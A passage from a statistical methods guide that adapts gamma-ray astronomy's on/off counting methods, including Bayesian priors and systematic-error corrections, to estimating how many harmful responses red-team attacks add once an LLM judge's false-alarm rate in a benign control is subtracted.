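Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the true $s$ lies in a given range. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 27.3 does not give this probability, although many readers think it does. The analyst starts from a prior, a distribution describing what is known about $s$ and $B$ before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed counts. Rescaling the product so that it totals 1 gives the posterior, which describes what is known after the test. The method works for any counts, including zero, but the answer depends on the prior.

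### From the control to the background

The control comes first, because it bears only on $B$. A common choice when nothing is known in advance is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson mean is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. Its appeal is that the conclusions stay the same if the analyst works with, say, the logarithm of $B$ instead. Multiplying it by the Poisson probability of $N_{\rm off}$ flags gives

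$$p(B\mid N_{\rm off})=\frac{B^{N_{\rm off}-1/2}\,e^{-B}}{\Gamma(N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12)}.$$

This is a gamma distribution with shape $N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12$, whose mean and variance both equal the shape. With 24 control flags, $B$ is about 24.5 with a standard deviation of 4.9. The background in the on sample is $b=\alpha B$, or about 12.25 with a standard deviation of 2.5. With one control flag, $b$ is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.61.

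Earlier control runs can be included by adding their counts and exposures. If the same judge had flagged 30 of 4,000 comparable benign responses last month, the two runs together would give a shape of $30+24+\tfrac12$ with twice the exposure, and the standard deviation of $b$ would fall to 1.8.

### Adding the on sample

For a known background, the on count is Poisson with mean $s+b$. Since $b$ is uncertain, the analyst averages that Poisson probability over the gamma distribution, which statisticians call integrating the background out. The integral has an exact answer as a finite sum, set out by Casadei (2014), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of "on/off" measurements*:

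$$p(s\mid N_{\rm on},N_{\rm off})\;\propto\;\pi(s)\,e^{-s}\sum_{m=0}^{N_{\rm on}}\binom{c+m-1}{m}\frac{s^{\,N_{\rm on}-m}}{(N_{\rm on}-m)!\,(1+1/\alpha)^m}.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the prior for the signal and $c=N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12$. For fractional $c$, the binomial coefficient is $\Gamma(c+m)/[\Gamma(c)\,m!]$. Each term covers the case in which $m$ of the on flags are background and the other $N_{\rm on}-m$ are signal.

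The sum is simplest with flat priors, which treat all values of $s$ and of $B$ as equally likely. Then $\pi(s)$ is constant and $c=N_{\rm off}+1$. D'Amico, Terzić and colleagues (2021), in *Signal estimation in On/Off measurements including event-by-event variables*, show that the posterior is then a weighted average of gamma distributions. The weight for $j$ signal flags is proportional to

$$w_j=\binom{N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}-j}{N_{\rm off}}\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)^{j},\qquad j=0,\dots,N_{\rm on}.$$

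For counts of 4 and 1, the weights for $j=0$ to 4 are 5, 12, 27, 54 and 81, which add up to 179. The probability that all four flags are signal is 81/179, or 45%, and the probability that none is signal is 5/179, or 3%, whereas a frequentist interval does not give probabilities for how many of the observed flags are signal.

To get limits on $s$, the analyst divides the weights by their total and uses

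$$P(s>x)=\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{a Poisson count with mean }x\text{ is at most }j),$$

which takes a few lines in any language with a Poisson distribution. The 95% upper limit is the $x$ at which this equals 0.05, here 8.3 harmful responses. The most probable value of $s$, the mode, is 3.1. The shortest interval holding 95% of the probability, found by requiring equal density at both ends, runs from 0.05 to 8.4. Bayesians call this a credible interval.

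### How much the prior matters

Knoetig uses Jeffreys's rule for $s$ and $B$ jointly, which gives a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{B(s+\alpha B)}$. The published posterior contains two hypergeometric functions, but there is an easier way to compute it. Nosek and Nosková (2016), in *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements*, show that the same posterior follows from giving the two expected counts separate Jeffreys priors and then requiring the signal to be positive. So the analyst can:

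1. draw an expected on count from a gamma distribution with shape $N_{\rm on}+\tfrac12$;
2. draw $B$ from a gamma distribution with shape $N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12$;
3. subtract $\alpha B$ from the first draw and throw away negative results.

The surviving values are draws from the posterior for $s$. Using $N_{\rm on}+1$ and $N_{\rm off}+1$ as the shapes gives the flat-prior posterior.

| Posterior for $s$ | 27 and 24, flat | 27 and 24, Jeffreys | 4 and 1, flat | 4 and 1, Jeffreys |
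|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 14.8 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Shortest 95% interval | 4.4 to 27.1 | 4.2 to 26.7 | 0.05 to 8.4 | 0.07 to 7.9 |
| 95% upper limit | 25.5 | 25.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

In the running example, the choice of prior hardly matters, and both intervals are close to the profile-likelihood interval of 4.5 to 27.3. With five flags in total, the upper limits under the two priors differ by about 6%. The lower limits of 0.05 and 0.07 are not evidence of added harm, because both priors assign zero probability to a signal of exactly zero.

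The prior matters most when the on sample has no flags. Under flat priors, only one term of the sum remains, and the posterior is $e^{-s}$ regardless of the control count. The 95% upper limit is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 harmful responses, which is 0.15% of the 2,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, the limit is lower and depends on the control.

| Flags in the control, with none in the on sample | 95% upper limit, flat | 95% upper limit, Jeffreys |
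|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| 24 | 3.00 | 2.85 |

The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to small values of $s+\alpha B$. When the background is close to zero, this means more weight on small values of $s$, which lowers the upper limit on $s$. Unlike the Feldman-Cousins construction, neither prior gives a tighter limit when the judge is noisy. The flat prior is safer for a report that nothing was found, because it gives the higher limit.

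The flat prior is a worse choice for claiming that something was found. In the simulations that tested Li and Ma's formula, Babenov and Satunin also measured how often each prior led to a false detection. With an expected background below 2, the flat prior's rate reached about 8%, against a nominal 5%, and at a background of 20 it was still about a fifth too high. A prior proportional to $1/\lambda$ for each expected count $\lambda$ gave a rate below 5% but led to more missed signals. The Jeffreys prior's rate stayed close to 5% once the background exceeded 0.5, and its rate of missed signals was up to two percentage points lower than that of Li and Ma's formula. When the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, the error rates of all the methods rose together.

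### The probability that there is only background

The methods so far assume that there is some signal and estimate its size. Knoetig first tests whether there is any signal, giving $s = 0$ and $s > 0$ a prior probability of one half each. If the posterior probability that $s = 0$ falls below a threshold chosen in advance, the analyst claims a detection and reports the posterior for $s$ with an interval. Otherwise, the analyst reports an upper limit, which is still computed by assuming that a signal exists.

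The difficulty lies in the first step. The Jeffreys prior is improper, meaning that the area under it is infinite, so it cannot be scaled to 1 and any multiple of it is equally valid. When estimating $s$ this is harmless, because the multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. In comparing two hypotheses, each has its own prior with its own multiplier, $c_0$ for background only and $c_1$ for signal plus background, and the ratio stays in the answer. Written with ordinary gamma functions, Knoetig's odds in favour of background only are

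$$\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{\alpha^{N_{\rm on}}\,\Gamma(N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12)}{(1+\alpha)^{N_{\rm on}+N_{\rm off}}\,\Gamma(N_{\rm on}+\tfrac12)\,\Gamma(N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12)\,P_+},$$

where $P_+$ is the share of the draws in the recipe above that come out positive. The data say nothing about $c_0/c_1$.

Knoetig sets the ratio by supposing that neither sample contains a single event. Knoetig argues that this result cannot make a signal more likely, and also assumes that it changes nothing, so both hypotheses keep their probability of one half. The ratio is then $2\arctan(1/\sqrt\alpha)/\sqrt\pi$, which is 1.08 for $\alpha=0.5$. Ahnen (2015), in *On the On-Off Problem*, restates the method and calls this step a "minimal sample device". With this ratio, the probability of background only is 0.0069 for counts of 27 and 24, and 0.044 for 4 and 1. A ratio ten times larger would raise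 the 0.044 to 0.31, and one ten times smaller would lower it to 0.005.

Casadei objects that counting zero events is not the same as making no measurement. Finding no flags in 4,000 control responses would show that the background is small. Finding none in 2,000 red-team responses would limit how large the signal could be, and so should arguably raise the probability that there is no signal. Casadei concedes that this intuition is also open to criticism, but thinks the assumption is too doubtful to base a hypothesis test on.

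Nosek and Nosková also reject the assumption, but their method moves the probability the other way. When both counts are zero, it gives a probability of $(2/\pi)\arctan\sqrt\alpha$ that the signal is not positive. For $\alpha=0.5$ this is 0.39, so a red team with no flags in either set would conclude that its attacks probably add harm. They find this intuitive because the control is larger. But the result comes from the prior, which in effect adds half a flag to each count, and half a flag in 2,000 responses is a higher rate than half a flag in 4,000. Three careful treatments of the same zero counts disagree even on the direction, so the counts alone cannot determine the probability.

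Casadei's alternative drops the comparison of hypotheses. It also avoids applying Jeffreys's rule to two parameters at once, where the rule is known to behave badly. The analyst first integrates out the background, which leaves a model with $s$ as its only parameter. For that model Casadei (2011), in *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments*, had already derived the reference prior, a prior designed to let the data influence the result as much as possible. If the background is known precisely, it reduces to

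$$\pi(s)=\sqrt{\frac{b_0}{s+b_0}},\qquad b_0=\alpha\left(N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12\right).$$

In the running example $b_0$ is 12.25, so this prior gives $s=15$ about two-thirds of the weight it gives $s=0$. *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments II* (Casadei, 2014) reports that a flat prior comes close to the reference prior only when the background is very high. The simple formula is accurate to within 1% if $1/\alpha$ exceeds 4 or $N_{\rm off}+\tfrac12$ exceeds 40. The running example meets neither condition, with values of 2 and 24.5, so the full reference prior is safer there.

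For a clear signal, the choice of prior makes little difference. The Fermi space telescope recorded 15 photons during one gamma-ray burst and 19 in a much longer background exposure, with $\alpha=0.063$. Both methods give a most probable signal of 13.28 photons, with 68% intervals of 9.8 to 17.4 for Knoetig and 10.4 to 18.2 for Casadei. Casadei concludes that the reference prior gives more cautious upper limits for faint bursts. The published limits need checking, however, because Casadei lists a 99% limit of 4.93 for a burst with no photons in the on sample. With $N_{\rm on}=0$ the posterior is $e^{-s}$ multiplied by a falling prior, so the limit cannot exceed $\ln 100$, or 4.61.

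### Other Bayesian answers, and why none is a p-value

Nosek and Nosková's probability of no source is the share of draws that the recipe discards. The calculation treats $s$ as a difference that can be positive or negative, with no extra probability placed on exactly zero. Gillessen and Harney (2004), in *Significance in gamma-ray astronomy*, work with the share of all flags expected to fall in the on sample, which is one third if there is no signal and higher if there is a signal. They find the largest credible interval for that share that excludes one third, and report the probability inside it. For the two examples, this probability is about 99.8% and 99.4%.

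Knoetig, citing P. Gregory's 2005 textbook *Bayesian Logical Data Analysis for the Physical Sciences*, notes that this overstates the case for a source because it leaves out the simpler hypothesis that there is none. Gregory includes that hypothesis and avoids the arbitrary constant by giving the signal a flat prior up to a maximum, $s_{\max}$. This makes the prior proper, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of $s_{\max}$. Setting it to 2,000, the number of responses, shifts the result towards the no-signal hypothesis, because it spreads the prior over hundreds of values that the counts rule out.

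| Quantity | 27 and 24 flags | 4 and 1 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Knoetig: probability of background only | 0.0069 | 0.044 |
| Nosek and Nosková: probability that $s$ is not positive (Jeffreys) | 0.0020 | 0.016 |
| Gillessen and Harney: probability outside their interval | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Bounded flat prior, $s_{\max}=50$: probability of background only | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Bounded flat prior, $s_{\max}=2{,}000$: probability of background only | 0.70 | 0.98 |
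| Exact binomial p-value | 0.0030 | 0.045 |

The p-value of 0.0030 is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the attacks add no harm. Knoetig's 0.0069 is the probability that the attacks add no harm, given the split and even starting odds. If the analyst had started out 90% sure that the attacks add no harm, that probability would rise from 0.0069 to 0.06, and the 0.044 would rise to 0.29, but the p-values would not change. The 0.044 is close to the p-value of 0.045 only by coincidence.

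For most red teams, estimating the size of $s$ is more useful than testing whether it is zero. Adversarial prompts are unlikely to add exactly zero harm, whereas a patch of sky may contain no source at all. A posterior for $s$ also avoids the arbitrary constant.

### A Bayesian route to the exact p-value

One Bayesian calculation does reproduce a p-value exactly. The analyst gives the background a flat prior, uses the control to update it, and predicts the on count with no signal. The prediction is

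$$P(n)=\binom{n+N_{\rm off}}{n}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\right)^{N_{\rm off}+1}.$$

With one control flag and $\alpha=0.5$, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 flags in the on sample are 108/243, 72/243, 36/243 and 16/243. They add up to 232/243, which leaves 11/243 for four or more flags, the same value the exact binomial test gave. Cousins and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree, which they call remarkable because one averages over an uncertain background and the other eliminates it. This Bayesian method therefore has the binomial test's guarantee against overstating significance.

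The guarantee does not hold for other priors. Casadei computes significance the same way but with the Jeffreys prior for the background, which gives 0.026 instead of 0.045 for these counts. The two priors differ by half a flag, which is enough to change the result from borderline to fairly convincing.

### Using the judge's score for each flag

The methods above count every flag equally, although a judge's scores may indicate that some flags are much more certain than others. D'Amico and colleagues had the same problem with telescope software that scores how closely each event resembles a gamma ray. They keep every event and weight it, whereas the usual approach is to discard events beyond some cut-off.

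The method needs the density of the score $x$ among signal events and its density among background events. It multiplies the weight $w_j$ for $j$ signal flags by an average over every way of choosing which $j$ flags are the signal. The term for each choice is the product of the signal densities of the chosen flags and the background densities of the others. We can compute the average without listing the choices. The product of $p(x_i\mid\text{background})+z\,p(x_i\mid\text{signal})$ over all flags is a polynomial in $z$, and its coefficient of $z^j$ is the sum of the terms for all choices of $j$ flags. Dividing this coefficient by $\binom{N_{\rm on}}{j}$ gives the average.

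Suppose that, in the second example, two of the four flags have scores five times as common among harmful responses as among false alarms, and the other two have scores five times as common among false alarms as among harmful responses. The weights for zero to four signal flags then change from 5, 12, 27, 54 and 81 to 5, 31.2, 130.7, 140.4 and 81. The probability that all four flags are signal falls from 45% to 21%. Three becomes the most probable number, at 36%, followed by two, at 34%.

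In simulations of the MAGIC telescopes, the estimates scattered about 15% less than with the best cut-off when the signal was a tenth the size of the background, and about 20% less when it was a hundredth. These figures assume correct densities. When D'Amico and colleagues took the signal density from simulated gamma rays that did not quite match real ones, the method underestimated the signal.

The same problem would be harder for a red team. It would need enough human-confirmed harmful responses to estimate how the judge scores harmful output, and those responses would have to resemble the harm in the current test. The control can supply the scores of false alarms only if false alarms have the same score distribution on red-team responses as on benign ones. Plain subtraction requires the two false-alarm rates to be equal, but it doesn't require the scores to match.

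The analyst would also have to keep some threshold for what counts as a flag, because a red team fixes its totals in advance, here at 2,000 and 4,000. If every response entered the count, those totals would carry no information about harm. A telescope's total count is informative because the number of events it records in a fixed time is random. With only 27 flags, reading them all takes less work and is more reliable than modelling their scores. The method becomes more useful when there are thousands of flags and people can label only a sample.

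## Choosing a control with the same false-alarm rate

The estimate of 15 harmful responses takes the background ratio $k$, the judge's false-alarm rate in the on sample divided by its rate in the control, to be 1. For other values of $k$, the excess is

$$N_{\rm on}-k\alpha N_{\rm off}=27-12k.$$

The excess falls to zero at $k=27/12=2.25$. At that ratio the judge wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless responses in the control and 1.35% in the on sample, which accounts for all 27 flags. It would still classify more than 98% of harmless responses correctly in both samples, so high overall accuracy does not rule out the possibility that every flag is a false alarm.

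Because $k$ appears in the model only as a multiplier of $\alpha$, the significance formulas still work with $k\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$.

| $k$ | Background flags | Excess | Excess rate | Significance (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 21 | 1.05% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 0.75% | 2.87 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 12 | 0.60% | 2.09 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 9 | 0.45% | 1.45 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 0.15% | 0.42 |
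| 2.25 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As $k$ increases, the one-sided p-value rises above 0.05 at about $k = 1.4$, well before the estimated excess falls to zero. The two counts are not enough to determine $k$, because there are three unknowns. They only make very high values of $k$ implausible, since the expected background cannot be far above the 27 flags that the judge raised.

### Why harmless responses to attacks look different

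A benign prompt usually gets a helpful answer, while a red-team prompt often gets a refusal. Some refusals are a single sentence, but others repeat the request, explain at length why it is dangerous or offer a safe alternative. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) used three small language models to judge whether responses of several types complied with a harmful request. Gemma 4 12B misclassified 38% of generic refusals and 24% of refusals that offered a safe alternative as compliant. Ministral 3 8B made almost no such mistakes. The percentages are rough, since they are consistent with only about 34 responses of each type, but the gap between the two models is far too wide to be due to chance.

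Other harmless responses answer the wrong question. In one example, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The model instead gave advice on investigating a hacked wallet, and a judge counted that response as a successful attack. *GuidedBench* (2025) sorts false alarms into similar types, including responses that agree to help and then refuse, and responses that misunderstand the question, such as cake instructions for someone who asked about a bomb.

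Attacks can also produce garbled text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a defence called circuit breakers trains models to produce nonsensical output when a request is unsafe. Such a model might produce many garbled responses in the on sample and none in the control. The effect on $k$ would depend on the judge. The yes/no judges that Davis and colleagues tested flagged none of the incoherent responses, but a simple check for refusal phrases flagged all of them.

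The definition of a false alarm is unsettled for partial answers. Davis and colleagues count an incomplete answer to a harmful request as a success for the attacker. The five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* puts some incomplete answers at level 2, which is harmless, and partial compliance at level 3, which is harmful. Benign prompts rarely produce answers near that boundary, so a benign control provides little information about how often the judge misclassifies them.

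Some of these differences can lower $k$. A competent judge rarely flags a one-line refusal, so a sample full of them could have a lower false-alarm rate than a control full of long answers. Suppose, with invented rates, that the 2,000 red-team responses consist of 1,700 short refusals with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 250 long warnings or redirections with a rate of 6%, and 50 garbled responses with a rate of 2%. The expected number of false alarms is $1.7+15+1=17.7$, which makes $k$ about 1.5. If all 2,000 were short refusals, the expected number would be 2 and $k$ would be about 0.17. Because $k$ depends on the mix of responses as well as the judge, it can change when the developer updates the tested model, even if the judge stays the same.

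### Measurements of how much the rate varies

The clearest measurements come from a related kind of classifier, which detects instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails, web pages or tool outputs an AI agent reads (prompt injection). Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these detectors. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker and no language model. One of the detectors, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench.

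Using web pages as the control for this detector would give a $k$ of about 60 on AgentDojo and 134 on τ-bench. Using one set of tool outputs as the control for the other would be much better, but $k$ would still be 2.2, almost exactly the break-even value in the running example. For other detectors, the error is in the opposite direction.

| Detector | Flagged in ordinary text (READMEs, emails, web pages) | Flagged in AgentDojo outputs | Flagged in τ-bench outputs |
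|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The detectors' ranking by false-alarm rate was largely the same on both agent benchmarks. That helps with choosing a detector, but subtracting false alarms requires the rate itself. These detectors look for hidden instructions rather than harmful answers, and most are much smaller than the language models usually used as judges. The figures therefore show how much a false-alarm rate can vary between kinds of harmless text, but they do not predict $k$ for a particular red team.

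*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to judge whether a model had refused or complied, and it was right on 98.33% of 120 validation examples. On a test of false refusals, where models turn down legitimate requests, the same judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge with instructions written for that test scored 0.81. The first judge assessed compliance rather than harm, but a red team that validated its own judge on clear-cut examples could be misled in the same way.

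*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses to attacks. The best evaluator, JADES, had a false-alarm rate of 5.8% on the set with refusals and 3.9% on the set without them. For the JailbreakBench judge, the published scores on the second set imply 30 false alarms among 257 failed attacks, or 12%.

All of these rates are far above the 0.6% in the running example's control. At 3.9%, 2,000 harmless responses would produce 78 false flags, nearly three times as many flags as the judge raised in total. So if the running example's judge resembled these evaluators, most of its on sample would have to be much easier to judge than Mu's examples, many of which are deliberately ambiguous. A few hundred ambiguous responses would still be enough to explain the whole excess.

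A judge's accuracy also depends on which model and attack produced the responses. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and up to 58% of Gemma-27B's. These figures can't be converted into $k$, because the audit covered only flagged responses, but they suggest that a red team comparing two attacks should estimate $k$ for each. Otherwise, the attack whose harmless responses are more confusing to the judge will look more effective.

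### Four kinds of control

Ordinary user prompts are the easiest control to collect, and they show how often the judge would raise false alarms in everyday use. But they differ greatly from red-team prompts. Most concern harmless topics, and the model answers nearly all of them.

A second option is benign prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two public collections. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions. Both were designed to detect models that refuse too much. They are also useful here because they draw some refusals along with answers full of alarming words. However, the refusals tend to be mistakes and may not read like refusals of truly dangerous requests.

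The red team can also write a benign version of each of its own prompts. A request for a convincing phishing page might become a request for a training page that teaches staff to recognise one. Each benign prompt then matches the topic, language and format of the original. The model will usually comply, so the control still lacks refusals and evasions. If the red team keeps the attack's wrapper around the benign request, such as its role-play story or string of odd characters, the control will include some of the garbled and stilted text that the attack causes.

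The last option uses harmless responses to the red-team prompts. People read a random sample of responses and confirm which are refusals, and the analyst calculates the share of those refusals that the judge flagged. The readers must not know the judge's verdicts, because if they confirmed only unflagged responses as refusals, the measured false-alarm rate would be zero no matter how often the judge flagged harmless responses.

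| Control | What it matches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user prompts | Everyday use of the model | Dangerous topics, refusals, effects of the attack |
| Benign prompts with alarming words | Vocabulary, some refusals | The red team's own topics and formats |
| Benign rewrites of each prompt | Topic, length, language, format and, if kept, the attack's wrapper | Refusals and evasions |
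| Confirmed refusals | The actual prompts and the tested model's style of refusing | Redirections, garbled text and partial answers |

When false alarms are rare, the analyst needs many confirmed refusals to estimate the false-alarm rate. If the judge flags one refusal in 200, then 400 confirmed refusals will contain about two flags, which is too few for a useful rate. Confirmed refusals work best alongside another control. The analyst can estimate a false-alarm rate for each type of harmless response and weight the rates by how common each type is in the on sample, as in the invented mix above.

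The question the judge is asked may rule out some controls. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, the yes/no judge was asked whether the response complied with the request. On a benign control it should say yes to every helpful answer, so the control count would be meaningless. The HarmBench classifier, one of the six that Mu tested, needs a description of a harmful behaviour to compare with the response. Benign rewrites solve this problem because each has a harmful original. The analyst can show the judge the original request with the response to the rewrite, to measure how often it mistakes a harmless answer on the same subject for the forbidden one. Pairing responses to ordinary prompts with random harmful requests would make the task too easy. The judge would seldom mistake a pasta recipe for a phishing page, so the control would have almost no flags and $k$ would be very high.

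Gamma-ray astronomers face a similar choice. Berge and colleagues list five properties of an ideal background: it comes from the same period, position in the camera's view and part of the sky as the signal region, consists of the same type of event, and contains many events. None of the five methods they compare has all five properties. The template method is the most similar to using confirmed refusals as a control, because it estimates the background from events that the software has rejected as not looking like gamma rays. These events match the signal region in position and time but are of a different type.

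### Matching the details

Whichever kind of control the team chooses, some differences are avoidable.

The control should match the red-team prompts on topic first, because judges find some harms much harder to recognise than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, better with explicit content such as violence, and more reliable in some languages than others. If a quarter of the red-team prompts concern fraud and a tenth are in Hindi, the control should have the same proportions, and preferably the same share of Hindi prompts about fraud.

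The length of a response can affect its false-alarm rate. Meta's Prompt Guard detectors, which Liu tested, process long inputs in segments of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and Liu used the highest segment score. A longer text therefore has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each segment had an independent 0.3% chance, the false-alarm rate would be 0.3% for a one-segment refusal and about 1.2% for a four-segment answer. With such refusals in the on sample and such answers in the control, $k$ would be about 0.25. Matching prompt lengths does not prevent this, so the analyst has to compare response lengths.

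Format had a large effect on false alarms in Liu's experiments. Removing the field names from structured tool outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its detection rate. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that formatting changes reduced the reliability of language-model judges more than changes of meaning did. Attacks that ask for answers as code, tables or encoded text therefore need a control made of benign prompts that ask for the same formats. Encoding may also make the reference labels less reliable. In the Chinese benchmark from *Who Judges the Judges?*, 465 of 37,660 responses were labelled "disputed", and 365 of those came from two attacks, one that encoded the question and one that demanded an encoded answer.

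The tested model should have the same settings in both samples, including its system prompt, maximum response length and temperature, which controls how random its wording is. A high temperature in the on sample alone could produce extra garbled text. The judge's settings and instructions should match too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the judge's usual inconsistency. If the judge runs on a company's servers, the safest approach is to judge both samples in the same session, in random order, in case the company updates the model.

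### How large an error is tolerable

Even careful matching leaves some doubt about $k$. Astronomers have the same doubt about $\alpha$, which for them also covers the telescope's acceptance of events. Spengler (2015), in *Significance in Gamma Ray Astronomy with Systematic Errors*, works out when they can ignore it by comparing two sources of error in the excess. If there is no signal, chance alone gives the excess a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1+\alpha)N_{\rm off}}$. An error of $\sigma_\alpha$ in $\alpha$ shifts the excess by $\sigma_\alpha N_{\rm off}$. Requiring the second to be much smaller than the first, and dividing both by $\alpha N_{\rm off}$, gives

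$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha}{\alpha}\ll\sqrt{\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha N_{\rm off}}}.$$

For a red team, the relative error on $k$ replaces $\sigma_\alpha/\alpha$. In the running example, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{1.5/12}$, or 35%.

The error on $k$ has to be well below that figure. In Spengler's simulations with no signal, Li and Ma's significance began to vary more than it should once the error exceeded about a tenth of the limit, or 3.5% here. The H.E.S.S. telescopes come close to that standard, since their acceptance typically departs from the assumed symmetry by about 3%. A red team is unlikely to know $k$ that well, but the rule is strict. The squares of independent errors add, so a 10% error on $k$ would widen the spread of the excess by only 4%, compared with 41% for a 35% error.

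When the error is too large to ignore, the significance formula can include it. Spengler treats the true ratio as normally distributed around the assumed one. Written for $k$, with an assumed value of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, the result is

$$S_{\rm mod}=\min_k\sqrt{S^2(k\alpha)+\left(\frac{k-1}{\sigma_k}\right)^2},$$

where $S(k\alpha)$ is Li and Ma's significance with $k\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. The background-only explanation may choose whichever $k$ suits it best, but pays a penalty for moving away from 1. With $\sigma_k=0.3$, the best choice is about 1.4. The expected counts are then 21 and 30, the counts contribute 2.86 under the square root and the penalty adds 1.78, so the significance is $\sqrt{4.64}$, or 2.15.

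| Standard deviation of $k$ | Significance for 27 and 24 flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 |
| 0.15 | 2.59 |
| 0.3 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 |

Spengler considers only errors up to 15%, because a wide normal distribution would allow negative ratios. *Significance of an Excess in a Counting Experiment* (Vianello, 2018) studies the same model without that limit. In Vianello's simulations, the model worked well for positive excesses, even with a standard deviation of 0.9, as long as the expected control count was at least 5.

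Vianello also suggests a cruder check: raise the background by a fixed percentage and recalculate. In a simulated gamma-ray burst with 69 photons in the on sample, 1,046 in the off sample and $\alpha=0.03$, the significance is 5.7 standard deviations. It falls to 5.0 if the true background is 10% higher, and to 4.5 if it is 20% higher. Astronomers usually want 5 before claiming a discovery, so this claim depends on knowing the background to within 10%. The first table in this part of the calculation shows the same check for the running example, with $k$ from 0.5 to 2.25.

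### Putting a range or a prior on $k$

A team that can defend a range for $k$, but not a distribution, can report the results at both ends. If the range is 0.8 to 1.5, the excess is 17.4 flags at $k=0.8$ and 9 at $k=1.5$. Sampling error widens the range of the excess. The 95% profile-likelihood interval for $k=0.8$ extends to about 29 flags, and the one for $k=1.5$ includes zero. The combined interval is therefore 0 to 29 flags, or 0 to 1.5% of the red-team responses, compared with 0.23% to 1.37% when $k$ is exactly 1.

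A Bayesian analyst can extend the sampling recipe for the Jeffreys prior by drawing $k$ from its own prior and subtracting $k\alpha B$ instead of $\alpha B$. A lognormal prior, under which the logarithm of $k$ is normally distributed, keeps the ratio $k$ positive. If the prior's median is 1, doubling and halving are equally likely.

| Prior for $k$ (lognormal) | Central 95% of the prior | Mean of the draws for $s$ | Standard deviation |
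|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | – | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| Median 1, standard deviation of $\ln k$ 0.3 | 0.56 to 1.80 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Median 1.5, standard deviation of $\ln k$ 0.3 | 0.83 to 2.70 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

(These means and standard deviations include the negative draws, which the recipe then discards.)

The prior's median matters more than its width. Centring the prior on 1 means believing that the control is as likely to overstate the background as to understate it. A team has no grounds for that belief if it used ordinary user prompts for the control and a judge known to misjudge refusals. Confirmed refusals and per-type false-alarm rates are the best basis for choosing the median. Without them, the prior is largely a guess, and the team should show how the answer changes under a different prior.

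### Why a larger control does not help

A larger control reduces only the random error. With 40,000 control responses and 240 flags, $\alpha$ would be 0.05 and the background would still be 12. The standard error of the excess would fall from 5.7 to 5.3. But if $k$ were really 1.5, the excess would still be 6 flags too high.

Making the whole evaluation 100 times larger would cut the standard error of the excess rate from 0.29 to 0.03 percentage points, but the error from assuming $k=1$ would stay at 0.3 percentage points, so the interval would be narrow and would almost certainly miss the true excess rate. Spengler's limit on the relative error, before dividing it by ten, would also shrink from 35% to 3.5%.

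A larger control may even be worse. Berge and colleagues note that a bigger off region reduces background fluctuations but may increase systematic error, because it takes in parts of the camera's view that are less like the source region. A red team makes the same trade-off if it adds thousands of ordinary prompts to 400 careful rewrites. In an example from Vianello, a simulated source has a significance of 6.6 with 12,301 background counts from its immediate surroundings. Using a background ten times larger, gathered over a long period and with a systematic error of 15%, reduces the significance to 3. That error would have to fall to about 6% to bring the significance back above 5.

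### Testing one control against another

Comparing two benign controls can reveal an error that enlarging a single control would hide. The analyst treats one control as the on sample and the other as the off sample, then runs the usual test. Neither should contain added harm, so a significant excess of flags means that either the judge's false-alarm rate differs between them or one contains more real harm. Reading the flagged outputs would show whether the harm is real.

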